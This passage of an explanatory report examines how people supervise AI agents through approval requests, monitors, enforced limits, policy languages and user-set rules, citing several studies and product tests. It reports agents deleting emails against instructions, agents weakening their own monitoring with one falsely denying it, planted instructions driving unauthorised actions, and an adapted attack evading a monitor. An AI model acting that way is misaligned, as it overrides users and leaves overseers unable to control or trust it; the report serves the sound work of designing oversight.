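The statements on participants' screens were correct, but in real use the monitor would have to work them out. The researchers therefore tested the monitor separately on 120 requests that broke the user's rules and 120 that didn't. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. It detected 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones.

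It also wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless requests, a false positive rate of 4.2%. If one request in 1,000 were a violation, only about 2% of its alerts would be correct.

The researchers also let the monitor block actions without involving a person. In runs with planted instructions, this reduced how often two small agents carried out unauthorised actions, from 43.3% to 5.0% of runs for one and from 48.3% to 5.8% for the other. Each agent also completed 4 fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. In clear cases, an automatic block may therefore protect the user better than any of the four screens, although the tests used different scenarios and can't be compared directly.

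The monitor depended heavily on its records and on the user's restriction. When the researchers removed the links between files and their sources, it caught only 60.0% of cumulative violations. Without the user's restriction, it caught 37.5% and its false alert rate rose to 12.5%, so general warnings about sensitive actions are a poor substitute for checks based on what the user asked for.

An attack adapted to evade the monitor reduced its detection of cumulative violations to 75.0%. When some records were missing, the monitor caught 63.8% of these violations, and agents completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks because it blocked unknown cases. Missing records could be common in practice because current agent frameworks produce records inconsistently.

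### Faster checking and false confidence

When the monitor misses a violation, the user may get a clear, reassuring summary that is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that a display can help people check an agent's work faster but also make them more confident in their mistakes.

In three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, participants used a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. The studies began with the agent's normal display, a long list of steps and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three of those six participants noticed.

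The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain part of the gap. The flowchart may also have been less effective because it draws attention to the agent's process, which people who accepted wrong answers often said looked reasonable.

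For the final study, the researchers linked the list to the relevant steps and screenshots and compared this display with the normal one. Each participant judged two correct and two wrong answers with each display.

| | Normal display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when correctly finding an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

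The difference in accuracy is too small to mean much with 12 people. Judging by the published figures, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the slight improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. The rise in false confidence is also uncertain, because its interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one.

The new display marked completed requirements with green ticks, which may have encouraged this confidence. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete also got a tick. The ledger's monitor avoids this error because it doesn't use the agent's account. In the ledger study, participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. But participants saw only correct summaries, so the result doesn't show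 how they would respond to a wrong one. The ledger's designers call for a study that tests this.

### What a good request contains

For the invoice case, a good request might contain the following.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The user's own restriction | "Summary totals only" |
| The exact action | Send the current version of report.csv to the auditor's email address |
| The combined consequence | The auditor would receive a file built from raw invoice rows |
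| Whether the user can undo it | No, because deleting the email would not undo the disclosure |
| Evidence the user can check | Links to the file and to the step where the agent copied the rows |

The request should show the restriction because the user may have written it hours earlier and forgotten it. *SEAM* (2026), an experiment with AI agents, suggests how much this could matter. It asked agents whether to go ahead just before they committed to an action. Asking reduced harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 percentage points when the deciding fact was on the page in front of the agent, but changed almost nothing when the agent had read the fact several steps earlier. People may behave differently from agents.

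The request should show the exact action, taken from the monitor's records, and the approval should cover only that action. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes approvals that work once and expire if the circumstances change. For example, if a user approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the agent can no longer use the approval. An approval to send report.csv should also expire if the agent then edits the file.

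An approval request should describe the action's consequence briefly and show what is unknown. If the monitor can't determine what a script read, the request should list the source as unknown instead of leaving it blank.

Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be reversed and how. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for full reversal: there is a complete record of the earlier state, that state can be restored without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email to the auditor fails the last condition. Restoring a file can also cause new damage. In the paper's tests, putting back an old copy erased edits someone else had made since.

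Designers may find it hard to label correctly whether an action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for several hundred tools, and when one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft. A wrong "can be undone" label could make a user less careful, so the request should name the recovery method and let the user check it.

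Finally, the evidence must be easy to check. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people using agents that attackers had manipulated, and fewer than one in ten noticed. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because people took them as a sign of openness. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the user and take little effort to verify. In the invoice case, a link to report.csv would let the user see the raw rows within seconds.

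## How users set limits and how the limits are enforced

Users can avoid many approval requests by setting rules in advance, such as one that lets an agent read email but never delete it. A rule can be an instruction or an enforced limit. An instruction is text that the agent's model processes and usually follows. An enforced limit is a check by other software, which blocks a forbidden action even if the model loses track of the limit, misinterprets it or treats it as inapplicable.

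### An instruction that got lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to "confirm before acting" and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on, where she shut down all its processes.

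The same workflow had gone well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue thinks the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which software shortens the record of a long session so that the model can keep working, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, also blames the size of the inbox. Yue wasn't sure this was the full explanation. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one.

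On either explanation, the limit was one piece of text among many that the model was processing. If Yue is right about compaction, weeks of testing on a small inbox could not have revealed the problem. Afterwards the agent apologised and stored a "hard rule" in its memory to get approval before acting. That rule may last longer than a line in a conversation, but it is still text for the model to process, as the original limit was.

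An enforced limit would not have depended on the agent's memory. Yue could have given the agent access to read email but not delete it, if her email service offered that. Alternatively, a program between the agent and the mailbox could have held every deletion until she clicked a button to approve it.

Some enforced limits can still fail. A program that compares a payment with a £300 cap gives the same result every time. A plain-English rule applied by a separate model would also have survived the compaction of the agent's memory, but the model could misjudge a particular email.

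### Forms of limit

The simplest limits let users allow an action, require approval for it, or block it. The Claude chatbot, for example, offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission, such as creating a draft in Gmail. These settings take seconds to choose, but they are coarse. Blocking the travel assistant from sending email also stops it from writing to the hosts, while always allowing email lets it write to strangers too.

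A spending cap looks at the details of the call as well as the tool. In the documentation for AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, AWS gives the example of an agent that may process refunds of less than $500. The rule in Cedar, a formal language for access rules, includes the condition

context.input.amount < 500

so a refund of $499.99 passes and one of exactly $500 does not. A cap on purchases would work the same way. But a cap on each payment doesn't limit the total, and an agent could pay a £900 bill in four parts without breaking a £300 cap.

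To enforce a spending cap over a period, the software needs a record of earlier payments. AWS notes that plain Cedar can't express conditions about what has already happened in a session, so the company offers an extended language, Dogwood, that can. A monthly budget would need a record that outlasts the session. The software also has to count payments still in progress. If the assistant has £200 left and requests two payments of £150 at the same moment, software that counts only completed payments would allow both.

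Lists of approved recipients limit where information or money can go. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. The agent's one rule is that it may send the quarter's results only to addresses at the company's own domain until the earnings release. The rule allows an email to the company's controller but blocks one to an outside investor with a copy to a personal Gmail account. Checking the addresses is easy, but recognising unreleased results in the text of an email is harder, so Google uses a language model to judge that.

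A user can describe trusted places instead of listing recipients one by one. Claude Code's reviewer has a section for the web domains, cloud storage and internal services that count as "inside". By default, only the code repository the user is working in counts as inside, and Anthropic warns that sending data anywhere else could be a leak. An overly broad description is risky. If a user lists a public file-sharing site because the team keeps some documents there, the reviewer may also allow uploads to a stranger's folder on that site.

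An absolute prohibition is a never rule that holds even if someone later gives a good reason to break it. Google's rule about quarterly results applies "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority", which excludes arguments that an impatient executive or an impostor might use. But legitimate exceptions also have to wait until somebody changes the rule.

### Plain English and formal languages

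Many people can write a rule such as "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less", an example from Google Cloud's *Overview* of these policies. Google doesn't translate the rule into a policy language. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the judge checks it against the rule, using the user's request, the conversation and the available tools as context. The call must also match what the user asked for.

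The second check can catch actions that no rule covers. In Google's finance example, the agent reads a planning document with hidden instructions to delete some drafts. No rule mentions deletion, but the judge blocks the call because the user never asked to delete anything.

A judge can interpret rules that would be hard to program, but its verdicts may be inconsistent. Google therefore recommends starting with a dry run, in which people review the verdicts while the agent keeps working, before enforcing the rules. The judge also needs the relevant facts. If the agent's instructions don't include the date of the earnings release, the judge may be unable to determine whether the rule about quarterly results still applies. The judge doesn't evaluate streamed model responses, so a company whose agent uses streaming may have less protection than it thinks.

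Amazon uses a language model earlier, to turn the plain-English rule into a formal one. AWS says its software then uses automated reasoning to check for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. For example, no payment could satisfy a rule that allowed only payments both above £500 and below £200. After that, ordinary software can enforce the rule with the same result every time. But if the user typed £2,000 instead of £200, the rule would still be consistent, so the user would have to spot the mistake.

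Researchers have also designed policy languages specifically for agents. Michael and Roesner discuss two of them:

- Progent lets users write flexible rules within a fixed structure and choose one of three responses to a violation. In such a language, the cap for the travel assistant might amount to "if the tool is *pay* and the amount is above £300, ask the user".
- AgentSpec accepts arbitrary policies, including the user's own program code. This allows conditions that Progent's structure might not, but people who can't program would struggle to write such a policy or check one that somebody else had written.

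Michael and Roesner classify Progent's enforcement as deterministic, meaning it always treats the same call the same way. They place AgentSpec among systems that use AI to generate the enforcement code from the policy, an approach they don't consider deterministic. The enforcement of a precise policy can therefore still depend on how a model interprets it.

### Three actions under one set of rules

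Suppose a user gives the travel assistant these rules, and the software asks about any action that no rule covers.

| Rule | Type | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow | Read email, the calendar and travel websites |
| 2 | Allow | Pay up to £300 to an airline, rail company or hotel on the user's list |
| 3 | Ask | Make any payment that would take the trip's total above £800 |
| 4 | Allow | Email the hosts and the companies on the list |
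| 5 | Never | Email the passport scan |

The assistant has already spent £440. It now proposes three actions in turn.

| Proposed action | Matching rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a listed hotel £180, bringing the total to £620 | 2 | Allow |
| Pay a listed airline £280, bringing the total to £900 | 2 and 3 | Ask |
| Email the passport scan to the hotel, which wants it for check-in | 4 and 5 | Block |

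The software resolves the two conflicts by applying the strictest matching rule. If allow counts as 0, ask as 1 and never as 2, the decision on an action a is

decision(a) = the highest value among the rules that match a

If the most permissive rule won instead, the £800 budget would have no effect on ordinary bookings, because rule 2 would allow every payment of up to £300 to a listed company. Someone who writes a broad permission and a narrower restriction almost certainly wants the restriction to limit the permission.

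Other ways of resolving conflicts are less reliable. If the first matching rule applies, the airline payment goes through because rule 2 happens to be above rule 3. If the newest rule applies, a user who adds rule 4 for convenience after writing rule 5 unknowingly allows the assistant to email the passport scan. If the most specific rule applies, it is unclear whether that is rule 4, which is specific about recipients, or rule 5, which is specific about an attachment.

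When the strictest rule wins, the order of the rules doesn't matter. In this example, adding an ask or never rule also can't give the assistant more freedom, so users can add restrictions without rereading the whole list. AgentCore similarly allows a call only if a rule permits it and no rule forbids it, so an agent with no rules can't make any calls.

The method makes exceptions awkward. Suppose a visa agency needs the passport scan. Adding a rule that allows email to the agency has no effect because rule 5 is stricter, so the user has to rewrite rule 5 to say "except to the visa agency". Rule 3 causes a smaller nuisance. Once the trip has cost more than £800, the assistant has to ask about every payment, even a £4 bus fare, until the user raises the budget.

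Claude Code's reviewer lets listed exceptions override its rules for blocking actions. One default exception allows installing software packages that the project already lists as requirements. Narrow exceptions are convenient, but someone who writes a broad one, such as "email to travel companies is fine", could cancel a prohibition they had forgotten.

Even the strictest rule works only if the software recognises the action it covers. If the assistant copies the passport scan into a file called booking.pdf, a check that looks for the original file name will not apply rule 5 to the copy. To catch this, the software would have to track where the file's contents came from.

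### From a user's wish to an enforced rule

Michael and Roesner divide the process of limiting an agent into three stages. The user specifies a policy, such as that hotels must cost no more than £150 a night. The software derives an internal policy from it, and a mechanism enforces the internal policy while the agent works.

| Stage | In the hotel example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The user writes "no hotels above £150 a night" | The user forgets to mention breakfast or city tax |
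| Derivation | The software turns this into a limit on price divided by nights | The software applies £150 to the whole stay |
| Enforcement | A program checks each booking against the limit | The agent books through a website that the program doesn't check |

At each stage, designers decide how much to leave to the user. Some systems skip the first stage and have an AI predict the policy from the user's request. If the user asks for a hotel in London, the AI might infer that the assistant may pay hotels but not restaurants. This saves the user effort, but the user may not see the inferred policy before it takes effect. At the other extreme, the user writes the internal policy directly, so the software can't mistranslate it, but the user has to get it right.

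To see how researchers have approached these stages, Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026. Three aims came up repeatedly:

- Twelve systems reduce the work of writing policies. Six accept plain language, five predict the policy from context, and one predicts it from a small number of the user's past decisions.
- Eleven express policies formally, for example in a specialised language or with labels for private and public data.
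- Twelve enforce policies deterministically.

No system achieves all three aims. This seems to be difficult because policies are easiest to write in ordinary language, which a person or a program must then make precise. Michael and Roesner believe that a system could achieve all three, since some already achieve two. They counted design features and did not test whether the systems prevent unwanted actions, so a system that achieved all three would not necessarily protect people better. None of the 21 systems' enforcement software has been proved to work correctly.

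Only six of the systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two others learn from the user's choices to allow or deny actions, but users can't prevent or undo this learning. If the user approves a taxi late one night, such a system might treat taxis as always acceptable, and the user couldn't correct it.

### What users could control in five commercial agents

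Between late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents by granting permissions, assigning tasks and then trying to revoke the permissions. These agents generally did better than the research systems at letting users change their minds, but there were some serious exceptions.

| Agent | What the user could set | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Allow, ask or block for each permission | The software sometimes approved an action itself when the setting was "Needs approval" |
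| Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer | Access to a folder, including permission to delete files | The user could not revoke the access within the app |
| ChatGPT, in ordinary conversations | Approve or deny each action | The user could not approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT's agent mode, which operated a remote browser | Nothing | The agent could open Gmail without the permission it needed elsewhere in ChatGPT |
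| Codex | Whether a reviewer model handles approvals | The choice applied to every tool in the session |

In Cowork, a new session started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions stayed in the app's history and kept their access if the user reopened them. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could remove this access permanently only by using the operating system's own controls, if it had any, or by uninstalling the app. Someone who let Cowork delete files in a folder one afternoon could reopen the session weeks later and unknowingly restore that permission.

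Users could disable the Claude chatbot's silent approvals only by cutting off the tool completely. Michael and Roesner reproduced this behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They argue that such products give an appearance of control, because the frequent questions suggest that the user decides everything.

Some of these findings are now out of date. OpenAI has retired ChatGPT's agent mode, and some ChatGPT users can now approve low-risk actions in advance. Anthropic plans to make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps. This would change who approves actions, but wouldn't by itself let users take back access to a folder. It is unclear whether Cowork has since added a way to do that.

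### Adjusting a reviewer model

Users of Claude Code and Codex can also change the rules that a reviewer model applies when it approves or blocks actions on their behalf. This takes less work than writing a rule for every tool, since the reviewer already has a general policy.

In Claude Code, users can edit three parts of the reviewer's instructions: the description of trusted places, the list of things to block and the list of exceptions. They can't change the parts that tell the reviewer how to work out what a command really does or whether the user authorised it. Anthropic recommends editing the default lists instead of writing new ones. A user who wrote a new list about passports and payments could easily leave out the default rule against disabling logs.

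Codex users can write their own reviewer policy. OpenAI advises them to copy the whole default policy first and then adapt it. If users get too many reviews of harmless actions, OpenAI suggests widening the sandbox slightly so that those actions no longer need a review. For example, a user could give the agent access to one extra folder, or allow the exact command that runs a project's tests.

OpenAI warns against allowing a general-purpose command such as "python", which could run almost any program. Codex keeps records of past reviews, so users can see which harmless actions keep triggering reviews before they change anything.

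A custom policy changes what the reviewer looks for, but the reviewer still has to interpret it. A user who writes "never cancel meetings with other people" depends on the reviewer recognising that a calendar entry has guests. A permission enforced by ordinary software is safer for limits that must always hold.

### Custom anomaly detectors

Rules and reviewers act on single calls, but some limits concern patterns across several calls. For example, a travel company might want to know when its agent repeatedly books and cancels the same hotel, even if each booking is allowed. Google is developing a way for customers of its Agent Anomaly Detection service to describe such patterns. According to a Google engineer whom Pogorelec quoted in September, users will be able to combine detectors written in natural language with deterministic rules and test them on past traffic.

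The travel company might write "flag sessions in which the agent seems to be holding rooms without a real customer" and add a fixed rule for more than five cancellations in an hour. A language model could judge the first condition, and ordinary software could count the cancellations.

Testing the detector on past traffic would show how many alerts it would have raised. Suppose it flags 60 of last month's 2,000 sessions and staff find that 3 were real problems. Its precision is 5%, and the company can narrow the description before anyone has to deal with 60 alerts a month. The test shows less about misses, because staff would have to review the other 1,940 sessions to find any. The company should also try the revised detector on a different month, since a description adjusted to fit one month's sessions may do worse on new ones.

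If these detectors work like the rest of the service, they will report problems without blocking anything, so a company that wanted to stop the sixth cancellation would still need an enforced limit on the cancellation tool.

### What an organisation can fix

Several products let administrators set limits that users can't loosen, because a limit that employees can switch off protects the organisation only while they all leave it on.

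- In ChatGPT workspaces, administrators' approval settings override employees' own.
- In Codex, an organisation can set part of the reviewer's policy centrally. An employee may have a personal policy too, but the organisation's takes precedence.
- In AgentCore, rules can depend on the user's role, the tool and details such as the amount or region. AWS says that its gateway checks every action that passes through it, outside the agent's code, so rewriting the agent doesn't remove the check.
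- With Google's semantic governance policies, legal or compliance staff write rules for a whole agent or a single tool. Administrators also decide whether to keep the check against the user's request, which is on by default.

Some of these controls are easier to bypass than others. AgentCore enforces formal rules, so an employee can't argue for a $600 refund and get it approved when the cap is $500. In Google's system, a language model makes the decision, so it could still wrongly allow an unusual case. Google presents its policies as an addition to fixed access controls, not a replacement.

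Giving the organisation's settings precedence can also prevent an employee from setting a stricter limit. Suppose the company lets agents spend up to £500 without asking, but the employee prefers £100. If the company's setting overrides the employee's, an agent can make a £300 payment without asking. If the software applies the stricter setting, the agent has to ask the employee first, and the company's £500 limit is still respected. The rule for resolving conflicts in the trip example would work here too.

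### Keeping limits out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own limits may remove them while trying to do its job. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October. In each, an agent working on an ordinary task considered whether to keep a monitoring safeguard, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One later told the user, falsely, that it had not weakened the safeguard.

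OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour but said it might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish their tasks. The agents were able to change the monitoring, so it stayed in place only as long as they interpreted their instructions correctly. Yue's instruction to wait also depended on the agent interpreting it correctly.

The travel assistant could create this problem without bad intent. Suppose its rules are in a text file in the travel folder, and the user asks it to tidy the folder. The assistant might delete the file as clutter, or merge it with packing notes and lose rule 5. Asking the assistant whether the rules are still in force would not be reliable, given the false denial in the OpenAI case, so the user would have to check the settings or the logs.

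Anthropic's default policy requires its reviewer to block changes to the agent's own permission settings, and OpenAI has added a similar block to protect its monitoring. These safeguards are useful, but reviewers make mistakes. Storing the limits where the agent's account has no permission to write is safer, because the software can then block changes without judging the agent's reasons.

The agent may also be able to produce a forbidden result in a way that the limit doesn't cover. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) worked out which of 599 possible outcomes three coding agents could cause in different modes. The outcomes included deleting a file outside the workspace and reading a file of credentials.

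In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, the planning mode restricts the ordinary tool for editing files. The agent could still run commands in this mode, so it could bring about the same 537 outcomes as in the normal mode, although a user might expect planning mode to be much safer. The planning mode in Google's Gemini CLI removes the ability to run commands, and the agent could bring about only 76 outcomes there, compared with 552 in the other modes.

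In Codex, the choice of mode mostly affects whose agreement the agent needs. With full access, the agent could bring about all 599 outcomes alone. In the modes with approvals, it could bring about 597, but 279 of those required the user or a reviewer model to agree. These figures describe what is possible in each mode, not how often agents do it, and they depend on which outcomes the researchers chose to include.

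A user should therefore attach a limit to the thing that needs protection whenever possible, not only to one tool. If the travel assistant can't send the passport scan through its email tool but can open the user's webmail in a browser, rule 5 has a gap, which the user could close by keeping the scan in a folder the assistant can't read. Similarly, a £300 limit that the bank enforces on the card applies whether the assistant pays through an app, a website or a program it wrote.

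## Whether limits set by users prevent overreach

A spending cap that the bank enforces does little for someone who sets it at £50,000. User-set limits depend on people as well as software, and the case for them has four premises:

1. People know what they want an agent to do and not to do.
2. They can say so before the agent starts.
3. They will commit to it by choosing rules that settle later cases.
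4. The software can match each action to the right rule.

If all four held, users could decide once instead of dozens of times in the middle of other work, and nobody would have to rely on a reviewer model's guess about what the user had authorised. Yan tested this with people who don't write software and found that those who set their own rules let more overreach through than those who approved every action.

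### One simulated day, three designs

Yan recruited US residents from outside the software industry in August 2026 and paid each of them $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. The analysis covers 113 people. Each supervised a simulated assistant as it sorted out an inbox and calendar, got the user to the airport and finished the trip plans. The user's requests called for 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Nothing on the screens showed which actions were overreach.

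All participants first answered eight questions about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about or never do, with two questions each on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each participant then used one of three designs.

- **Approval of every action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** A model let 8 actions run and passed the other 10 to the participant. It could not block anything itself.
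- **Users' own rules.** The participant first set one rule (allow, ask or never) for each of the four kinds of action. Five harmless actions outside these kinds, such as adding the trip to the calendar, ran automatically.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
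| Time spent on permissions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, Yan estimated that users' own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% interval, 8.1 to 32.1). Users' rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions ran under all three designs, so the other two didn't block more overreach simply by refusing everything.

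The rules reduced the number of requests. They didn't reliably save time over a single day, but they might over a month, because users set them only once.

### How the overreach got through

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions between them.

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
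|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

The "never" rules blocked every overreach action they covered, and careless "allow" rules let through only 15 of the 148 actions that ran. Participants approved the other 133 by hand. They also approved each of the seven overreach actions more often than the other two groups did.

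| Overreach action | Approved, every-action group | Approved, automated-review group | Approved, own-rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
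| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this gap is a selection effect. People who strongly objected to an agent reading private messages could set "never" and not see the request, leaving more permissive people to answer it. But selection can't explain most of the gap. Even counting every automatic block as a refusal and every automatic run as an approval, 60% of the overreach in the own-rules group went ahead, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two groups.

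Alert fatigue doesn't explain this well either, because the people who got the most requests approved the smallest share of the overreach. Participants with their own rules spent about 9 seconds on each request, compared with about 8 seconds for those who were asked about every action, so they weren't obviously rushing. (The second average includes the five harmless actions, which were probably quick to judge.) People who have chosen "ask" may feel that they have already dealt with the risk and treat the request as a formality, but this is a guess, since Yan didn't collect participants' reasons.

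In the automated-review group, much depended on the participants' decisions. The model asked them about all seven overreach actions and three required ones: the airport ride and the deletion of a promotional email and a duplicate itinerary. Participants let 46% of the overreach through. If the model had refused all ten actions instead of asking, it would have blocked all the overreach, but also three useful actions. However, the overreach in this experiment was fairly easy to recognise, and reviewer models have done much worse on vague requests.

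### Whether an approved action is still overreach

One objection is that a user who approves an action has authorised it. For example, a traveller may be glad that the assistant thought of insurance. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which suggests that they thought it was helpful. Without the call, the approval rates for the three groups were 32%, 40% and 61%, so their order doesn't depend on it.

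The objection does limit what the blocking rate can show, because the rate measures whether the agent kept to the original task, and a user might reasonably want more than that. Yan therefore also compared outcomes with the answers participants gave before the task. They matched about 75% of the time when users had to approve every action and 74% with automated review. With users' own rules, the match was an estimated 3.3 points lower than with automated review. That difference could be due to chance, but the rules gave people no measurable advantage even by their own stated preferences.

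Participants did not notice a problem and reported a strong sense of control in all three designs. The group with its own rules felt no more or less in control than the others.

### Knowing what one wants

The first premise is partly true, because people can readily name things an agent should never do. In the survey of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information, and 56.1% said they would never give it administrator rights over the computer.

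Users may not stick to these preferences when they receive an actual request. In Yan's experiment, 56 requests were for an overreach action that the participant had earlier said an assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of them, and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, since $12 for insurance can seem more reasonable than an unspecified "optional add-on". They may also have answered one of the two questions carelessly.

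### Saying it in advance

A rule has to cover cases that its author hasn't seen. Bagdasaryan (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, points out that whether an agent should delete an email can depend on the email's content, whether it is in a work or personal account, and whether the user wants to clear out rubbish or remove something sensitive. A general rule about deletion ignores these differences. Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, give the example of someone who asks a user's agent for details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user knows whether that person is a relative.

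In 66 of 140 cases, one of Yan's participants gave different answers to the two questions about the same kind of action. For example, a person might let the assistant pay a small fee that a task required, but not buy an extra nobody had asked for. A single rule for all spending can't express both preferences, and 53 of these 66 cases ended in an "ask" rule.

Because the categories were broad, some "never" rules also blocked actions the user needed. The six "never" rules on spending, sending and deleting blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 required ones. The ten on private information blocked 20 overreach actions and nothing useful, because the day's tasks didn't require any private information. If everyone had chosen "never" for every category, the software would have blocked all the overreach, but also 6 of the 11 actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport.

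Narrower rules might avoid this. A traveller could allow payments for transport and forbid optional extras, which would permit the ride and block the lounge pass. But narrower rules take longer to write, and Yan's experiment didn't test them.

### Committing to a rule

Vague categories don't explain all the "ask" rules. For private information, where "never" would have had no downside, 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". This was understandable, since they couldn't know what would come up that day, but it meant the rule didn't prevent anything by itself.

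In another 22 cases, participants had answered both questions about a kind of action the same way, either "do it automatically" twice or "never" twice. Only 11 of these cases led to the matching rule. Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to it. The protection from an "ask" rule, the cautious middle option between "allow" and "never", depends entirely on how the user answers later.

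Software practitioners can also be reluctant to grant permissions in advance. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permissions and prefer an agent to ask each time, but half said they set limits in advance, for example through configuration files. One interviewee's team specified folders the agent couldn't touch and commands it couldn't use. People who know their tools may be better able to write rules they find acceptable.

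### How far to trust the experiment

Yan's participants had no money, messages or files of their own at stake. Real users might be more willing to forbid an agent from reading their bank records, or more careful when it asks for permission. They would also learn from experience, which participants had only one day to do. Someone who had approved three unwanted purchases, for example, might change the spending rule.

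Yan is the study's only author, and nobody else has published a replication. Yan also recruited extra people for the own-rules group after the first 100 submissions, so 19 of its 35 members were not randomly assigned. Without those 19, however, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 points compared with approval of every action and 19.0 compared with automated review.

The groups also differed in several ways, including how many requests people saw and when they made their decisions. The experiment therefore shows that this design performed poorly, but not whether letting users write rules makes them less careful or whether a design with narrower rules would fail in the same way.

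### Matching actions to rules

The fourth premise didn't affect these results because Yan assigned every action to the correct category by hand. In a real product, software would have to work out that a tool with a name like "purge_items" falls under a rule about deletion.

Yan built a program to do this and tested it separately. When an agent connects to a service, a language model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs and assigns labels such as "delete", "send" or "spend". The program stores the labels and applies the user's rules whenever the agent calls the tool. Three people independently labelled 120 tools for comparison, and Yan used 20 of these tools to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model's full set of labels matched the human labels for 69% of tools, and its main label matched for 90%. A simpler method that looked for words such as "delete"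 got the main label right for 78% of all 120 tools.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and stopped 4% of the tools it should have allowed. When the program sent uncertain cases to the user, 11% still got through without review, and unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. This helped only a little because the model was usually confident when it was wrong.

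The 14% is a share of tools, not actions. If a user forbids deletion and the agent has seven deletion tools, the rule would miss one on average. Because the program stores each label, the agent could then use that tool repeatedly without triggering the rule. The labels can also vary between runs. When Yan had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them inconsistent action labels.

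The true error rate could be lower for ordinary products, since Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools. It could also be higher, because the test didn't include descriptions that developers wrote to mislead the model. The program also doesn't read the details of each call, so a tool that can run any command gets the same label whether it lists files or deletes them.

Agents can overreach even after a user has approved a specific action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security flaws that developers had fixed in three agent products. In 12, the user's approval didn't cover what the software actually did. In the other 5, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. Santos-Grueiro proposes rechecking the agent's authority at the moment its action takes effect.

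### Limits that people loosen

People who use agents every day often write rules that allow almost anything. Anthropic reports that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as one allowing any command that starts with "python".

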